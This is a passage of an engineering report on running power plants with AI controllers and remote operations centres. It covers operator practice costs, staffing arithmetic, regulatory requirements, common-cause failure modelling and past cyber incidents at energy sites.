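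Retirement alone is unlikely to reach 40 percent. The average age in these occupations was 42.5 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Power plant operators, distributors, & dispatchers*. Even for the nuclear industry, Power Magazine's *A Generational Turnover Could Jeopardize the Nuclear Industry’s Recent Momentum* forecasts that one in four employees will retire over a decade. An owner should plan for heavy turnover but also estimate its own retirements, because someone who leaves after thirty years takes much more knowledge than someone who leaves after three.

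Suppliers offer AI as a partial remedy for the loss of operating skill. Wafi wants it to capture what experienced operators know as those operators check its recommendations. According to Power Magazine, the automation company ABB has a tool that shows an operator facing an unfamiliar alarm what a comparable operator at another plant did and how it turned out. This could help with diagnosis, but it can't give a newcomer practice, and the other plant's example may mislead where the equipment differs.

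### What practice costs

Every way of keeping these abilities takes operators' time, and some also put the plant's output at risk. The table gives illustrative costs for 20 operators. The $49 hourly wage comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median for plant operators, and the $30 an hour in lost savings comes from the earlier steam example.

| Practice | Amount per operator | Yearly cost for 20 operators | Further costs |
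|---|---|---|---|
| Running with the AI off | 4 hours a quarter | $9,600 in lost savings | Greater risk of a trip |
| Simulator sessions | 8 hours a quarter | $31,360 in wages | The simulator, its upkeep and instructors |
| Drills at the plant | 1 hour a month | $11,760 in wages | Time to invent new faults |
| Site weeks for remote staff | One 40-hour week a quarter | $156,800 in wages | Travel, and cover at the remote centre |

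Scheduled manual running costs little because operators do it during a normal shift. Switching off the AI gives them practice in choosing setpoints, while the conventional control system still moves the valves. To practise hand control, they also have to put individual loops in manual, which is riskier. If running loops in manual raised the chance of a trip by one in 5,000 per hour, and a trip cost $100,000, 320 hours a year would add an expected cost of $6,400 a year. An owner can reduce the risk by choosing times when the grid has plenty of spare power and by practising on one loop at a time.

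Running a plant by hand seldom gives operators practice in diagnosing faults, because trainers should not cause faults in a working plant. A simulator can imitate a failed sensor, a jammed valve or bad advice from the AI. Vermeulen argues that long apprenticeships are no longer sustainable and that simulators can help newcomers learn faster. This is plausible, but Schneider Electric has an interest in that conclusion.

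How closely the simulator behaves like the plant matters more than how it looks. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 0.94 standard deviations when people were later tested in the same conditions as their training, and by 2.07 when the conditions had changed. The second figure is based on only four results, so its size is uncertain. Still, an owner who updates the AI controller or replaces a valve should budget for updating the simulator too, though even a good simulator won't teach operators to recognize a failing bearing by its sound.

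Drills cost less and can include field operators, who may have to find a valve in the dark and turn it. The pilots' results suggest that repeating the same few faults adds little, so the trainer should vary the faults and sometimes give no warning. A crew can also talk through a fault at the control panel without touching anything. This tests whether they know what to do, but not whether they could do it in time.

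Rotation is the most expensive item in the table, although operators do useful work during their weeks on site. It is also the only one that maintains a remote operator's knowledge of a particular plant. An operator who spends one week a quarter on site but covers four plants sees each only once a year, and each may change a lot between visits. Assigning every operator one or two home plants would help.

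Crews can practice some abilities less often than others. Casner and colleagues note that US rules let pilots fly in visual conditions without passengers after almost two years of inactivity, but set a six-month limit for instrument flying, which is more mentally demanding. A plant could likewise have crews practice diagnosis every month or two and hand control less often, then adjust both intervals based on their test results.

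### What the rules require

US federal nuclear regulations require licensed operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the control room each calendar quarter (section 55.53(e), in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*). That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures, before they resume.

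This rule protects knowledge of the plant better than it protects manual skill. Under the eCFR, operators are "actively performing" the job if they hold a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, so someone could meet the minimum by supervising automatic systems for 60 hours without moving a control.

The separate requalification rules, in section 55.59, cover manual skill. Operators must complete a training programme at least every two years and pass a written examination and a yearly operating test. The standard programme includes yearly exercises in start-up, shutdown, manual control of the feedwater or steam generators, and a power change of at least 10 percent with the control rods or coolant flow under manual control. Every two years, it adds practice in handling faults, such as a failed nuclear instrument or a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the reactor's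 power. Crews may use a simulator for exercises they can't do at the plant. The regulator can also approve a programme based on an analysis of the job instead, so not every plant has to follow the list item by item.

A newer rule, Section 53.815 in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, sets no minimum number of shifts for operators at "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which are designed to control accidents without depending on operators. The company must write its own programme for keeping operators proficient and familiar with the state of the plant, and for restoring proficiency after a lapse. Operators must still handle the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator in training, and the regulator must approve the training and examinations. A neighbouring section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars operators who don't comply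 with the programmes from any position that could involve the controls.

Dropping the fixed staffing minimum makes sense where the reactor can stay safe in an accident without operator action. The case for dropping it is weaker if the owner also expects operators to keep the plant generating through a fault.

Neither rule applies to fossil and hydro plants. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, state boards license some of their operators as stationary engineers, boiler operators or firefighters. Requirements vary by state and job, and operators whose work could affect the grid may need certification. Fully qualified operators also take regular training. In many places, therefore, the owner largely decides how often operators run the plant by hand. An owner who wanted a minimum could set it per calendar quarter, as the nuclear rule does, but count only the hours an operator works with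 the AI switched off.

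## How many people are needed, and where

An owner that wants one person at the controls at every hour of the year has to employ about five. The year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works roughly 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and the kind of training just described:

$$\frac{8{,}760}{1{,}700} \approx 5.2$$

Real rotas match this. The US Army Corps of Engineers employed five full-time operators at each of its six hydroelectric plants on the Missouri River to keep one on duty around the clock, according to Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation increasing plant efficiency*. Keeping a crew of three on duty takes 15 or 16 people, and removing one post eliminates five jobs.

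### What one post saves

At the $49 median hourly wage used earlier, five operators each paid for 2,080 hours a year cost about $510,000. Benefits and payroll taxes, at an illustrative 40 percent, bring that to about $710,000. An hour of work costs much the same in a remote operations centre, so the saving comes from sharing one operator among many plants. NAES's job advertisement *Control Room Operator* lists $40.52 to $52.00 an hour for running several peaking plants and battery sites from an office.

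A 500 MW plant that stands idle for a day loses 12,000 MWh of output. Suppose, for illustration, that it normally earns $15 per MWh above the cost of its fuel, and $125 during a shortage. The idle day then costs $180,000 at ordinary prices and $1.5 million during a shortage. Removing the post saves money only if it causes fewer than four extra days of outage a year at ordinary prices, or less than half a day at shortage prices.

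Long outages also matter more to the comparison than short ones. If nobody hears a failing bearing and the turbine needs a month of repairs, the plant loses $5.4 million in earnings, more than the post costs in seven years, and must also pay for the repair. Such a failure might happen once in ten or twenty years, so an owner that cuts the post and then has three years without one has learned little about whether the decision was right.

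A staffed post is harder to justify at a smaller plant. A 50 MW plant with the same margins loses a tenth as much for each day offline, so the post would have to prevent about 40 days of outage a year to pay for itself. This is probably the main reason small hydro stations and peaking plants lost their permanent crews first.

An owner who compares operators' wages only with lost output leaves out harm to the public, which mattered most at Taum Sauk. Unions have an interest in keeping jobs, and suppliers of remote control have an interest in cutting them, but the union that wanted round-the-clock operators at Taum Sauk was arguing about a plant whose worst failure was a flood.

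### How a remote operations centre works

Operators in a remote centre see the same screens as they would in the plant's control room and send commands over a communication link. The conventional control system and the protection system stay at the plant, so the control loops keep running and the trips still work if the link fails. Someone at the plant can also block remote control. Each generator on the Missouri has a local manual mode in which only the switches on the unit's own control board work.

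In POWER Magazine's *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations*, Andrew Robson of Siemens Energy, which sells remote operation, explains how the company runs plants remotely. The remote centre at first only monitors a new plant, then takes over control in stages. Several independent links connect the centre to the plant, over cable, mobile networks and sometimes satellite, and a second centre can step in if the first has trouble. If an unstaffed plant loses every link, the company sends an operator, and the unit shuts itself down if the operator doesn't arrive in time. Robson gives no figures for how often links fail, but automatic shutdown is the right last step because it works without a link.

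Siemens Energy runs the Leipheim gas plant in Bavaria entirely from Erlangen, and can bring it up to 300 MW within 30 minutes to support the grid. Yokogawa's *Unified Operator Interface Solution Enables Remote Operation* describes an earlier project to run four gas turbines at Somerton, Australia, from an existing control centre in Melbourne by the summer of 2002. GE Digital's *Remote Operations* (2021) lists a US generating company with unstaffed peaking units on a storm-prone coast, and a sponsored Siemens Energy article in POWER Magazine describes sites that have no operators present all weekend.

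Most of these plants run only when demand is high or the grid is in trouble, and the peaking units on the coast have no steam system. They therefore provide less evidence about a combined-cycle plant that runs for weeks at a time. Mitsubishi Power set out to test long-term remote operation on such a plant, T-Point 2, but the control room for the test was in Takasago, Japan, the same city as the plant. The test can show whether the controls work from another building, but not what happens when the nearest technician is two hours away.

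### From one plant to six

An operator usually comes to supervise many plants gradually. The Corps, for example, already had a remote centre on the Missouri, with one controller on duty. On a normal weekday the controller ran each plant for only about two hours, while the local operator walked round the equipment or dealt with a fault. The Corps then asked the engineering firm Black & Veatch whether the centre could run all six plants all the time.

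| Arrangement | Operators at the six plants | Staff at the remote centre | Total | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 30 | 5 | 35 | None |
| Two operators per plant | 12 | 12 | 24 | $582,238 (14.5%) |
| No operators at the plants | 0 | 12 | 12 | $1.4 million (36%) |

The remote centre more than doubles in size, because it would need two controllers by day and a dedicated engineer for the communication systems. Black & Veatch thought one controller might be enough for all six plants at night. In the middle row, the saving is only about $53,000 for each job removed, so the percentages are a better guide than the dollar figures to what an owner would save today.

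Black & Veatch advised keeping one operator at each of the two simplest plants and two at each of the others, all working mainly when maintenance crews were there. Having no operators at the plants would have been cheapest, but maintenance staff would have had to work at least 25 hours of overtime a week answering call-outs and doing other operating jobs. The firm also advised moving the centre into the Oahe plant, the most important of the six to the grid, so that one of the two controllers could deal with some of its alarms in person.

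### What shared staff do better

Few plants can afford a full-time specialist in turbine vibration or have enough work for one, but a remote centre can share one among many sites. Robson describes a German plant where remote specialists noticed small changes in a gas turbine's vibration, which routine inspections could easily have missed, and advised a repair before the turbine failed. Siemens Energy's teams have also talked less experienced plant operators through difficult procedures as they carried them out. A supplier chose these examples, but the reasoning for sharing specialists seems sound.

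Robson's second point, which bears on the loss of skill, is that centralisation can give control-room operators far more practice at starting plants than they would get at one site. Operators at a peaking plant rarely start it, yet the start has to work. In the earlier example of a plant with five crews, each crew took part in 12 starts a year. If a centre with five crews runs 20 such plants, each crew takes part in 240, or about one every working day. Centralisation does not teach operators local details such as which valve sticks in cold weather, and they learn little from the extra starts if they only watch an automatic sequence.

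Having fewer people on site also means fewer are exposed to high-pressure steam, high-voltage equipment and, in GE Digital's coastal example, hurricanes. The risk falls by a little less than the hours on site, because a resident crew spends most of its time near a machine that is working properly, while a technician called out at night drives to a faulty one and may be there alone.

Automation can also prevent human error, since an automatic sequence performs the steps of a start-up in the same order every time. People on site can make an accident worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. But a remote centre makes a new mistake possible, because an operator with several plants on screen can send a command meant for one plant to another.

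### When two plants need help at once

The usual argument for giving one operator many plants is that each rarely needs attention. Suppose each plant has a 0.1 percent chance of needing the operator to take over in any given hour, and each takeover lasts an hour. An operator with 20 plants would handle about 175 takeovers a year and be busy with them only 2 percent of the time, so an owner would be tempted to add more plants.

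The figure that matters more is how often a second plant needs help while the operator is busy with the first. If the plants fail independently, and *q* is the chance that any one of them needs a person at a given moment, the chance that two or more of *n* plants do is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

With 20 plants and *q* = 0.001, *P* is about 0.00019, or 1.6 hours a year. If each takeover lasts four hours instead of one, *q* rises to about 0.004. The table shows the hours per year in which two or more plants need a person at the same time, using the same illustrative rate of takeovers throughout.

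| Number of plants | One-hour takeovers | Four-hour takeovers | Eight-hour takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 6 | 24 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25 | 97 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 99 | 360 |
| 100 | 41 | 540 | 1,670 |

When the numbers are small, doubling either the number of plants or the length of a takeover roughly quadruples the overlap. The operator's average workload only doubles, so it gives little warning. Length deserves particular attention because keeping a plant running with a failed sensor can take a whole shift, while owners tend to think of a takeover as a few minutes at the controls.

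With 20 plants and four-hour takeovers, a lone operator would face 25 hours a year when more than one plant needs help. Adding a second qualified person cuts the time when there are too few operators to about 36 minutes a year, when three plants need help at once. The second person could be a supervisor or trainer who normally does other work, provided they can stop it immediately.

Reducing unnecessary calls helps just as much as reducing the number of plants. Dy Liacco, Mowrey and Villena argued in *Advanced Technology for the Control of an Unattended, Hydro Power Plant* (1983) that the basic problem of an unattended station is getting human help only when it is definitely needed, and that a duplicate computer doesn't solve this. If half of the calls in the example were false alarms that lasted as long as the real ones, removing them would cut the overlap by about three-quarters.

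When two plants need the same operator at once, the consequences depend on the plants. The operator can trip one and work on the other, which is normally safe but loses output. It becomes dangerous if the unattended plant has a fault that its protection system can't detect. All these figures are also based on the assumption that plants need help independently of one another, but a storm or a bad software update could make many need it at the same moment.

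### Jobs that need someone on site

Before anyone repairs a pump, an operator has to isolate it by opening its electrical breaker, closing the valves on either side, locking the breaker and valves, and checking that the pump is dead. A remote operator can open the breaker but can't fit the lock or see that the shaft has stopped. Much of the work that kept Black & Veatch from recommending unstaffed plants was of this kind.

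Other jobs can be done partly from a distance. In a fire, the centre can trip the unit and call the fire brigade, but the brigade needs someone who can tell it which equipment is still live. Cameras and gas detectors can find some leaks, but detecting an oil spill and reaching it in time was still an unsolved problem in the Missouri plans. A valve stuck halfway needs a person with a wrench unless the plant has a second valve that can be operated remotely. Inspection is the easiest job to postpone, so it is also the most easily neglected.

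Resident operators also take on duties outside their job descriptions. The Missouri crews sheltered campers during storms, listened to the marine radio and helped when boats capsized below the dams. One plant was the only source of power for a fish hatchery with electrically heated tanks, so a slow restart in winter could have killed the hatchery's endangered sturgeon. An owner should find out everything a crew does before removing it.

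For all of these jobs, travel time limits how far away staff can be. Black & Veatch accepted a response time of up to one hour for plants on the Missouri, partly because some of them help restart the grid after a blackout. The grid operator expected to need 30 to 45 minutes before those plants could feed power to the grid. The one-hour limit is fairly generous, since someone who took the full hour could arrive after the grid was ready.

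Halving the time allowed for a technician to reach a plant can more than double the number of bases needed. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to set off and then drives at 60 km/h. The technician can travel 50 km within an hour, but only 20 km within half an hour. The area one base can cover shrinks by a factor of more than six, so the owner would need about six times as many bases for plants spread evenly over a region. Each base also needs several technicians to share the on-call duty, which offsets part of the saving from the control room.

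Some firms sell both remote monitoring and on-site work. Hydropol's *24/7 Monitoring & Operation* offers hydro owners continuous monitoring from Prague, with staff who travel to find and clear faults and who reset the controls after lightning strikes. Whichever firm supplies the staff, someone must have authority over the plant at all times. California's regulator, the CPUC, expects owners to take reasonable steps to ensure that each unit and plant always has someone in charge who can make the necessary decisions.

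### Boilers that run for 72 hours

Owners of some steam boilers in Germany can get permission to run them for up to 72 hours without constant supervision. People sometimes cite this as a precedent for unstaffed power plants. It is a good precedent, mostly because of the conditions attached to the permission.

TÜV SÜD's *Prüfbericht zum Erlaubnisantrag nach §18 BetrSichV* (2024) is an inspector's report on one such boiler, at a plant in Bavaria that liquefies biomethane. The boiler burns natural gas at a rate of about 1 MW and makes 1.5 tonnes of steam an hour. The inspectors proposed these conditions, among others:

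- The boiler attendant must be present for every start, and must check the boiler in person within an hour after it and at least every 72 hours.
- If a controller or monitoring device stops working properly without shutting the boiler down, someone must watch the boiler continuously.
- If one of the limiters fails, which are the devices that cut off the heat at a fixed limit, the heat must go off at once.
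- A specialist must test the controls and limiters at least every six months.

They also wanted proof that the burner's control unit was suitable for continuous duty. Without that proof, the boiler could run unsupervised for only 24 hours.

Bosch, the boiler's manufacturer, designs all its high-pressure shell boilers to run for the same 72 hours without constant supervision, according to its *Anforderungen an den Betrieb ohne ständige Beaufsichtigung an Hochdruck-Kesselanlagen* (2024). Bosch notes that an owner may need extra automation to use the full 72 hours. For example, sludge collects at the bottom of a steam boiler, and if an attendant has to open the drain valve by hand several times a day, the boiler can't be left for three days even if the rules permit it.

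Austria's rules are more explicit about missed checks. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Automatisierter Betrieb von Dampfkesseln* (2012), a boiler that has run for 72 hours without an attendant checking its safety tests must shut down automatically within the next two hours, unless the owner uses an alternative scheme of monthly tests. After a safety shutdown, someone must reset the boiler on site. The European standard, iTeh Standards' *Shell Boilers*, likewise defines a lock-out as a shutdown that a person can clear only by hand at the boiler.

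The 72 hours is the longest gap between inspections, but the attendant must respond to a call much sooner. An annex to the Austrian ordinance, RIS's *Betriebsregeln für Dampfkessel ohne ständige Beaufsichtigung*, requires the attendant to be reachable at all times and able to get to a gas or oil boiler within two hours. For solid fuel the limit is ten minutes, which the inspection body can agree to extend to up to an hour.

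The difference between the fuels comes from stored heat. A gas flame goes out as soon as the valve closes, but a bed of burning wood or coal keeps boiling the water. The Austrian rules therefore require proof that the remaining heat can't boil the water down to a dangerous level after the fuel and water supplies both stop. In the standard test for a shell boiler, the hot gas at the level of the highest flue must cool below 400 °C before the water falls to 50 mm above that flue. Boilers with fast-acting burners and little heat-storing brickwork are exempt from the test.

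The 72-hour figure doesn't apply to a large power station. The gas turbines described at the start burn hundreds of times more fuel than the Bavarian boiler, and steam at over 500 °C passes into a turbine that can destroy itself if it spins too fast. An owner could still copy the automatic shutdown after a missed inspection, so that a plant couldn't run unvisited for weeks if somebody cancelled the visits to save money.

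### Three operators for twelve reactors

The American company NuScale tested whether a small crew could run its plant design, which has up to twelve small reactors and one control room. US rules would have required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant and tested the idea on a simulator with twelve workstations. A member of an NRC advisory committee said many of its members had been confused about which of the six operators did what.

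NuScale later cut the crew to three. By the shift arithmetic, filling three posts takes 15 or 16 people, compared with 31 for six posts and about 62 for twelve. These numbers cover only licensed operators, and the plant would still need field operators and maintenance staff.

The NRC's review, reproduced in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), describes how the company tested the smaller crew. Two crews went through three new scenarios. In one, NuScale made damage to a reactor core unavoidable to put the crew under stress. Another affected all the modules at once, so the crew had to carry out a long series of manual shutdowns. NuScale also added automation failures.

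The crews completed every task but one, an administrative job without a deadline, which they set aside to deal with a fault. Average workload ranged from 10 to 28 across positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest single score was 80, for one supervisor's frustration during the core damage scenario. The crews' situation awareness averaged 97 percent and never fell below 90 percent.

Those results are good, but they come from very few people. When two crews out of two succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent, by the calculation used earlier for eight crews. All three operators were also in the control room when each scenario began, although the staffing plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site. NuScale kept the details of the scenarios confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they included the test that an AI-controlled plant needs most, in which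 the automation gives a crew wrong advice.

The NRC accepted the plan mainly because the plant's operators have so little to do. In every accident the designers had to plan for, the reactors stay safe without any human action. In rarer accidents, where several safety systems fail, the analysis relies on two operator actions, and one person can do either from the control room with plenty of time to spare. NuScale's approval depends on both conditions. The simulator represented 50 MW modules, and when the company planned a version with 60 MW modules, the NRC wanted a new evaluation if the higher power meant that either condition no longer held.

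NuScale eliminated urgent operator tasks from its design before it reduced the crew. An owner that adds an AI controller to an existing gas plant and then cuts the crew has usually left the urgent work in place. Operators of the boiler with the jammed feedwater valve still have 15 minutes to respond, and somebody still has to open the bypass by hand.

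## When one failure reaches many plants

The estimate of how often one operator would face two takeovers at once assumed that each plant's problems were independent of the others'. That assumption doesn't hold for plants that use the same AI controller. If a supplier sends a faulty update to ten plants on Monday night, all ten may need an operator to take over on Tuesday morning, and the supplier's engineers will get ten calls for help at the same time.

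Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several units or safeguards. This requires something that lets the cause reach several units, which *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls a coupling mechanism. AI-controlled plants can have several such mechanisms.

| What the plants share | How one fault reaches all of them | When they fail |
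|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Every copy makes the same error in conditions missing from its training data | When those conditions arrive |
| Software update | The same bug installs everywhere | At once, or when something triggers the bug |
| Supplier | One stolen password opens every site | When the attacker chooses |
| Cloud service | The server that calculates the setpoints stops | Within one control cycle |
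| Communication link | The remote centre loses contact with every site | Immediately |

The shared model is the easiest of these to overlook. Identical pumps wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes from the day it is installed. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by all identical copies. The company behind the paper sells an AI system with built-in checks, but the point doesn't depend on its product. Weather can trigger the same mistakes at many plants at once. A regional heatwave, for example, brings the same unfamiliar air temperature to every plant on the same afternoon, probably when people most need the power.

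Different models can also fail together if they use the same data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that when groups of AI agents vote on a decision, a variety of models gives no protection if all of them receive the same faulty evidence. Two optimisers from rival suppliers could both plan for the wrong temperature if they buy forecasts from the same weather service.

Most shared faults would do little harm. Plants that lose a cloud optimiser can keep running on their last setpoints. If a bad model reduced the output of ten 400 MW plants by 2 percent, the grid would lose only 80 MW, but a fault that tripped all ten would be serious because the grid could lose 4,000 MW.

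### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often estimate the risk with the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The term $(1-\beta)\lambda$ covers independent failures, and $\beta\lambda$ covers failures with a shared cause. In its simplest form, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group.

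Suppose, for illustration, that ten plants use the same AI controller, and that each has a 1 percent chance in any month of a controller failure that trips the plant. Call this chance *q*. The chance that all ten trip together is then about

$$P_{\text{all ten}} \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^{10}$$

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all ten fail in a given month | Average wait |
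|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 billion billion | Effectively forever |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 833 years |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 167 years |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 83 years |
| 15% | 1 in 667 | 56 years |

Even when β is small, the chance of ten independent failures is negligible compared with the chance of a shared one. Better controllers also help less than an owner might expect, because halving *q* would only halve the chance of a shared failure, even though it would make ten independent failures 1,024 times less likely.

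The same arithmetic applies to safeguards within one plant. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers that may share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure. If each barrier fails independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables both once in 1,000 demands, both fail about once in 900. An alarm that reads the same temperature sensor as the AI controller therefore adds much less protection than its own reliability suggests.

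Field data suggest that engineers have tended to assume too low a β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed values of 11 to 20 percent for valves, detectors and measuring instruments, where an industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment while others had far too many, so an owner can't safely adopt the average.

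These figures are also of little use for learned models. For a bug in identical software, β depends mostly on whether the plants meet the triggering condition at the same time. It could be close to 100 percent for neighbouring plants if the error appears above 42 °C, but close to zero for an error triggered by a fault in a single plant's fuel supply.

An owner can't settle the question by waiting, either. With β at 10 percent, the ten plants would have about 11 separate controller trips in a decade and an 89 percent chance of no shared failure. If there were none, the record would look like good evidence that the plants only fail one at a time.

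### Losing several plants at once

Ten 400 MW plants produce 4 GW. When a grid loses that much generation, the turbines still running make up the difference for the first moments from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate of change is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P\, f_0}{2E}$$

Δ*P* is the lost power, $f_0$ is the normal frequency and *E* is the energy stored in all the rotating machines. The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1 percent fall in frequency releases about 2 percent of the energy. For an illustrative 50 Hz grid that stores 200 GW-seconds and loses 2 GW,

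$$\frac{2 \times 50}{2 \times 200} = 0.25 \text{ Hz per second}$$

Losing 4 GW doubles the rate at which frequency falls to 0.5 Hz per second. The true rate would be slightly higher, because the grid also loses the energy stored in the spinning turbines that disconnect. The rate also rises as wind and solar replace steam and gas turbines, since most wind and solar plants add little or no rotational energy to the grid unless their controls imitate its effect.

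When the grid's frequency drops, reserves stop the fall by automatically releasing capacity that generators and batteries have held back. Grid operators generally hold enough reserves to cover the largest single loss they plan for, such as the biggest generating unit or an important cable. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers within a fraction of a second to keep the rest of the grid running.

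Suppose the grid in the example has 2 GW of reserves, which rise steadily to full power over six seconds, and starts disconnecting customers at 49 Hz. After a 2 GW loss, the frequency falls to a minimum of 49.25 Hz and no customers are disconnected. After a 4 GW loss, it reaches 49 Hz in about 2.2 seconds, and the relays have to disconnect roughly 2 GW of demand. No operator could prevent that by taking over a plant, because even the fastest takeover in the earlier examples took several minutes.

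If ten 400 MW plants share a controller that can trip them all, the grid could lose 4 GW at once. The grid operator might not see this danger in advance, because the plants have different owners and the loss of any one is well within the reserve. Holding another 2 GW of reserve to cover the larger loss would cost about $88 million a year at an illustrative price of $5 per megawatt per hour. Preventing the plants from failing together is probably cheaper, but the grid operator first has to know which plants use the same software.

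### A satellite fails and 5,800 turbines keep running

The best-documented incidents involve shared communications and passwords on conventional control systems. They show how a fault or an attack can spread between sites, but not how often machine-learning models fail together.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted the KA-SAT satellite network and about 30,000 of its terminals across Europe. Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, used the network to monitor and control turbines remotely. In a statement republished by evwind, the company said it had only limited remote access to 5,800 turbines in central Europe, totalling 11 GW. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, because each could regulate itself without the link.

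If the turbines had needed contact to keep running, the grid would have suddenly lost 3.7 GW, assuming they were producing only a third of their capacity.

Enercon's service teams took weeks to restore the connections. By 22 March, 677 wind farms were back in contact and 618 were still cut off, according to a company press release on Windfair, *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that more than 95 percent of the affected turbines had reconnected by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Enercon had to replace damaged hardware in the turbines or move wind farms to mobile networks, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*. An owner whose AI controller depends on a remote link should therefore ask how the plant would run if the link were down for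 two months, as well as for two hours.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, says the farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the local grid operators, who could no longer control them remotely.

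The sites had the same weaknesses, so the attackers could repeat their methods from one to the next. Every farm had the same make of firewall, open to the internet and without a second login check. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software into one manufacturer's controllers, which then restarted endlessly. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites.

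The attackers had enough access to threaten generation at these farms. CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. That conclusion depends on the farms' combined output, not on any barrier between them.

The same attackers tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the malicious program.

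The attackers had more success at a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they used a mobile router at a wind farm to enter a private network that the local grid operator ran to communicate with such sites. A configuration mistake let any device on that network contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and they used that controller to reach the plant's control network.

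At about 7 a.m., a steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped. The attackers had switched the controllers off and locked them with a password. The plant's operators began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company at first blamed their engineers.

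The operators' success depended on good backups and people who knew how to load them. A remote centre would have struggled more if it relied on the same network the attackers were using. The reset also erased records that investigators needed, but getting the turbine running again in winter justified the loss.

Attackers may soon need less skill to do this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it.

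### The valve at Bremanger

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for four hours, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools in total. Nobody was hurt, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. The riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second, 40 times the extra flow.

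The dam's owner discovered the intrusion on 7 April, and the authorities heard about it three days later, according to Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack*. Operators regained control and stopped the flow. The dam mainly serves fish farming, as Water Power Magazine notes, so the intrusion did not threaten the national power supply.

The *National Threat Assessment 2026* from PST, Norway's police security service, blames a pro-Russian hacktivist group and calls the operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage. Press accounts that treat the incident as a near-disaster exaggerate. But according to *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, a notice from the petroleum safety regulator Havtil, PST was also investigating a similar attack on another Norwegian industrial system and considered the two connected.

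The four-hour delay is the most worrying part. Hackers who could open one valve unnoticed might open ten, and a different river might have people camping beside it. A flow meter and alarm separate from the hacked controls could have alerted the owner within minutes.

### Different suppliers

An owner can limit the size of a shared failure by buying AI controllers from more than one supplier. Suppose five of the ten plants in the earlier example use one supplier's controller and five use another's, with β at 10 percent for each group. A shared failure now removes 2 GW instead of 4 GW, but either supplier's controller can cause one, so the average time between shared failures falls from 83 years to about 42. This is better for the grid in the example, because its reserves can cover a 2 GW loss and customers stay connected.

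The benefit shrinks if both suppliers make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with AI systems that write software. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. The new experiment used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test and then ran on a million random inputs.

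Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Different languages and different coding systems did not prevent the overlap. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A power company could cause the same problem by giving two suppliers the same unclear description of how its boiler should behave.

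Ron and colleagues also grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million inputs, so an owner who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

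These were small programs with a known right answer, so the numbers don't apply to learned controllers. Voting would require three controllers at every plant, which costs far more than dividing the plants between suppliers. The optimisers might also disagree for good reasons, since two different steam setpoints can both be sensible.

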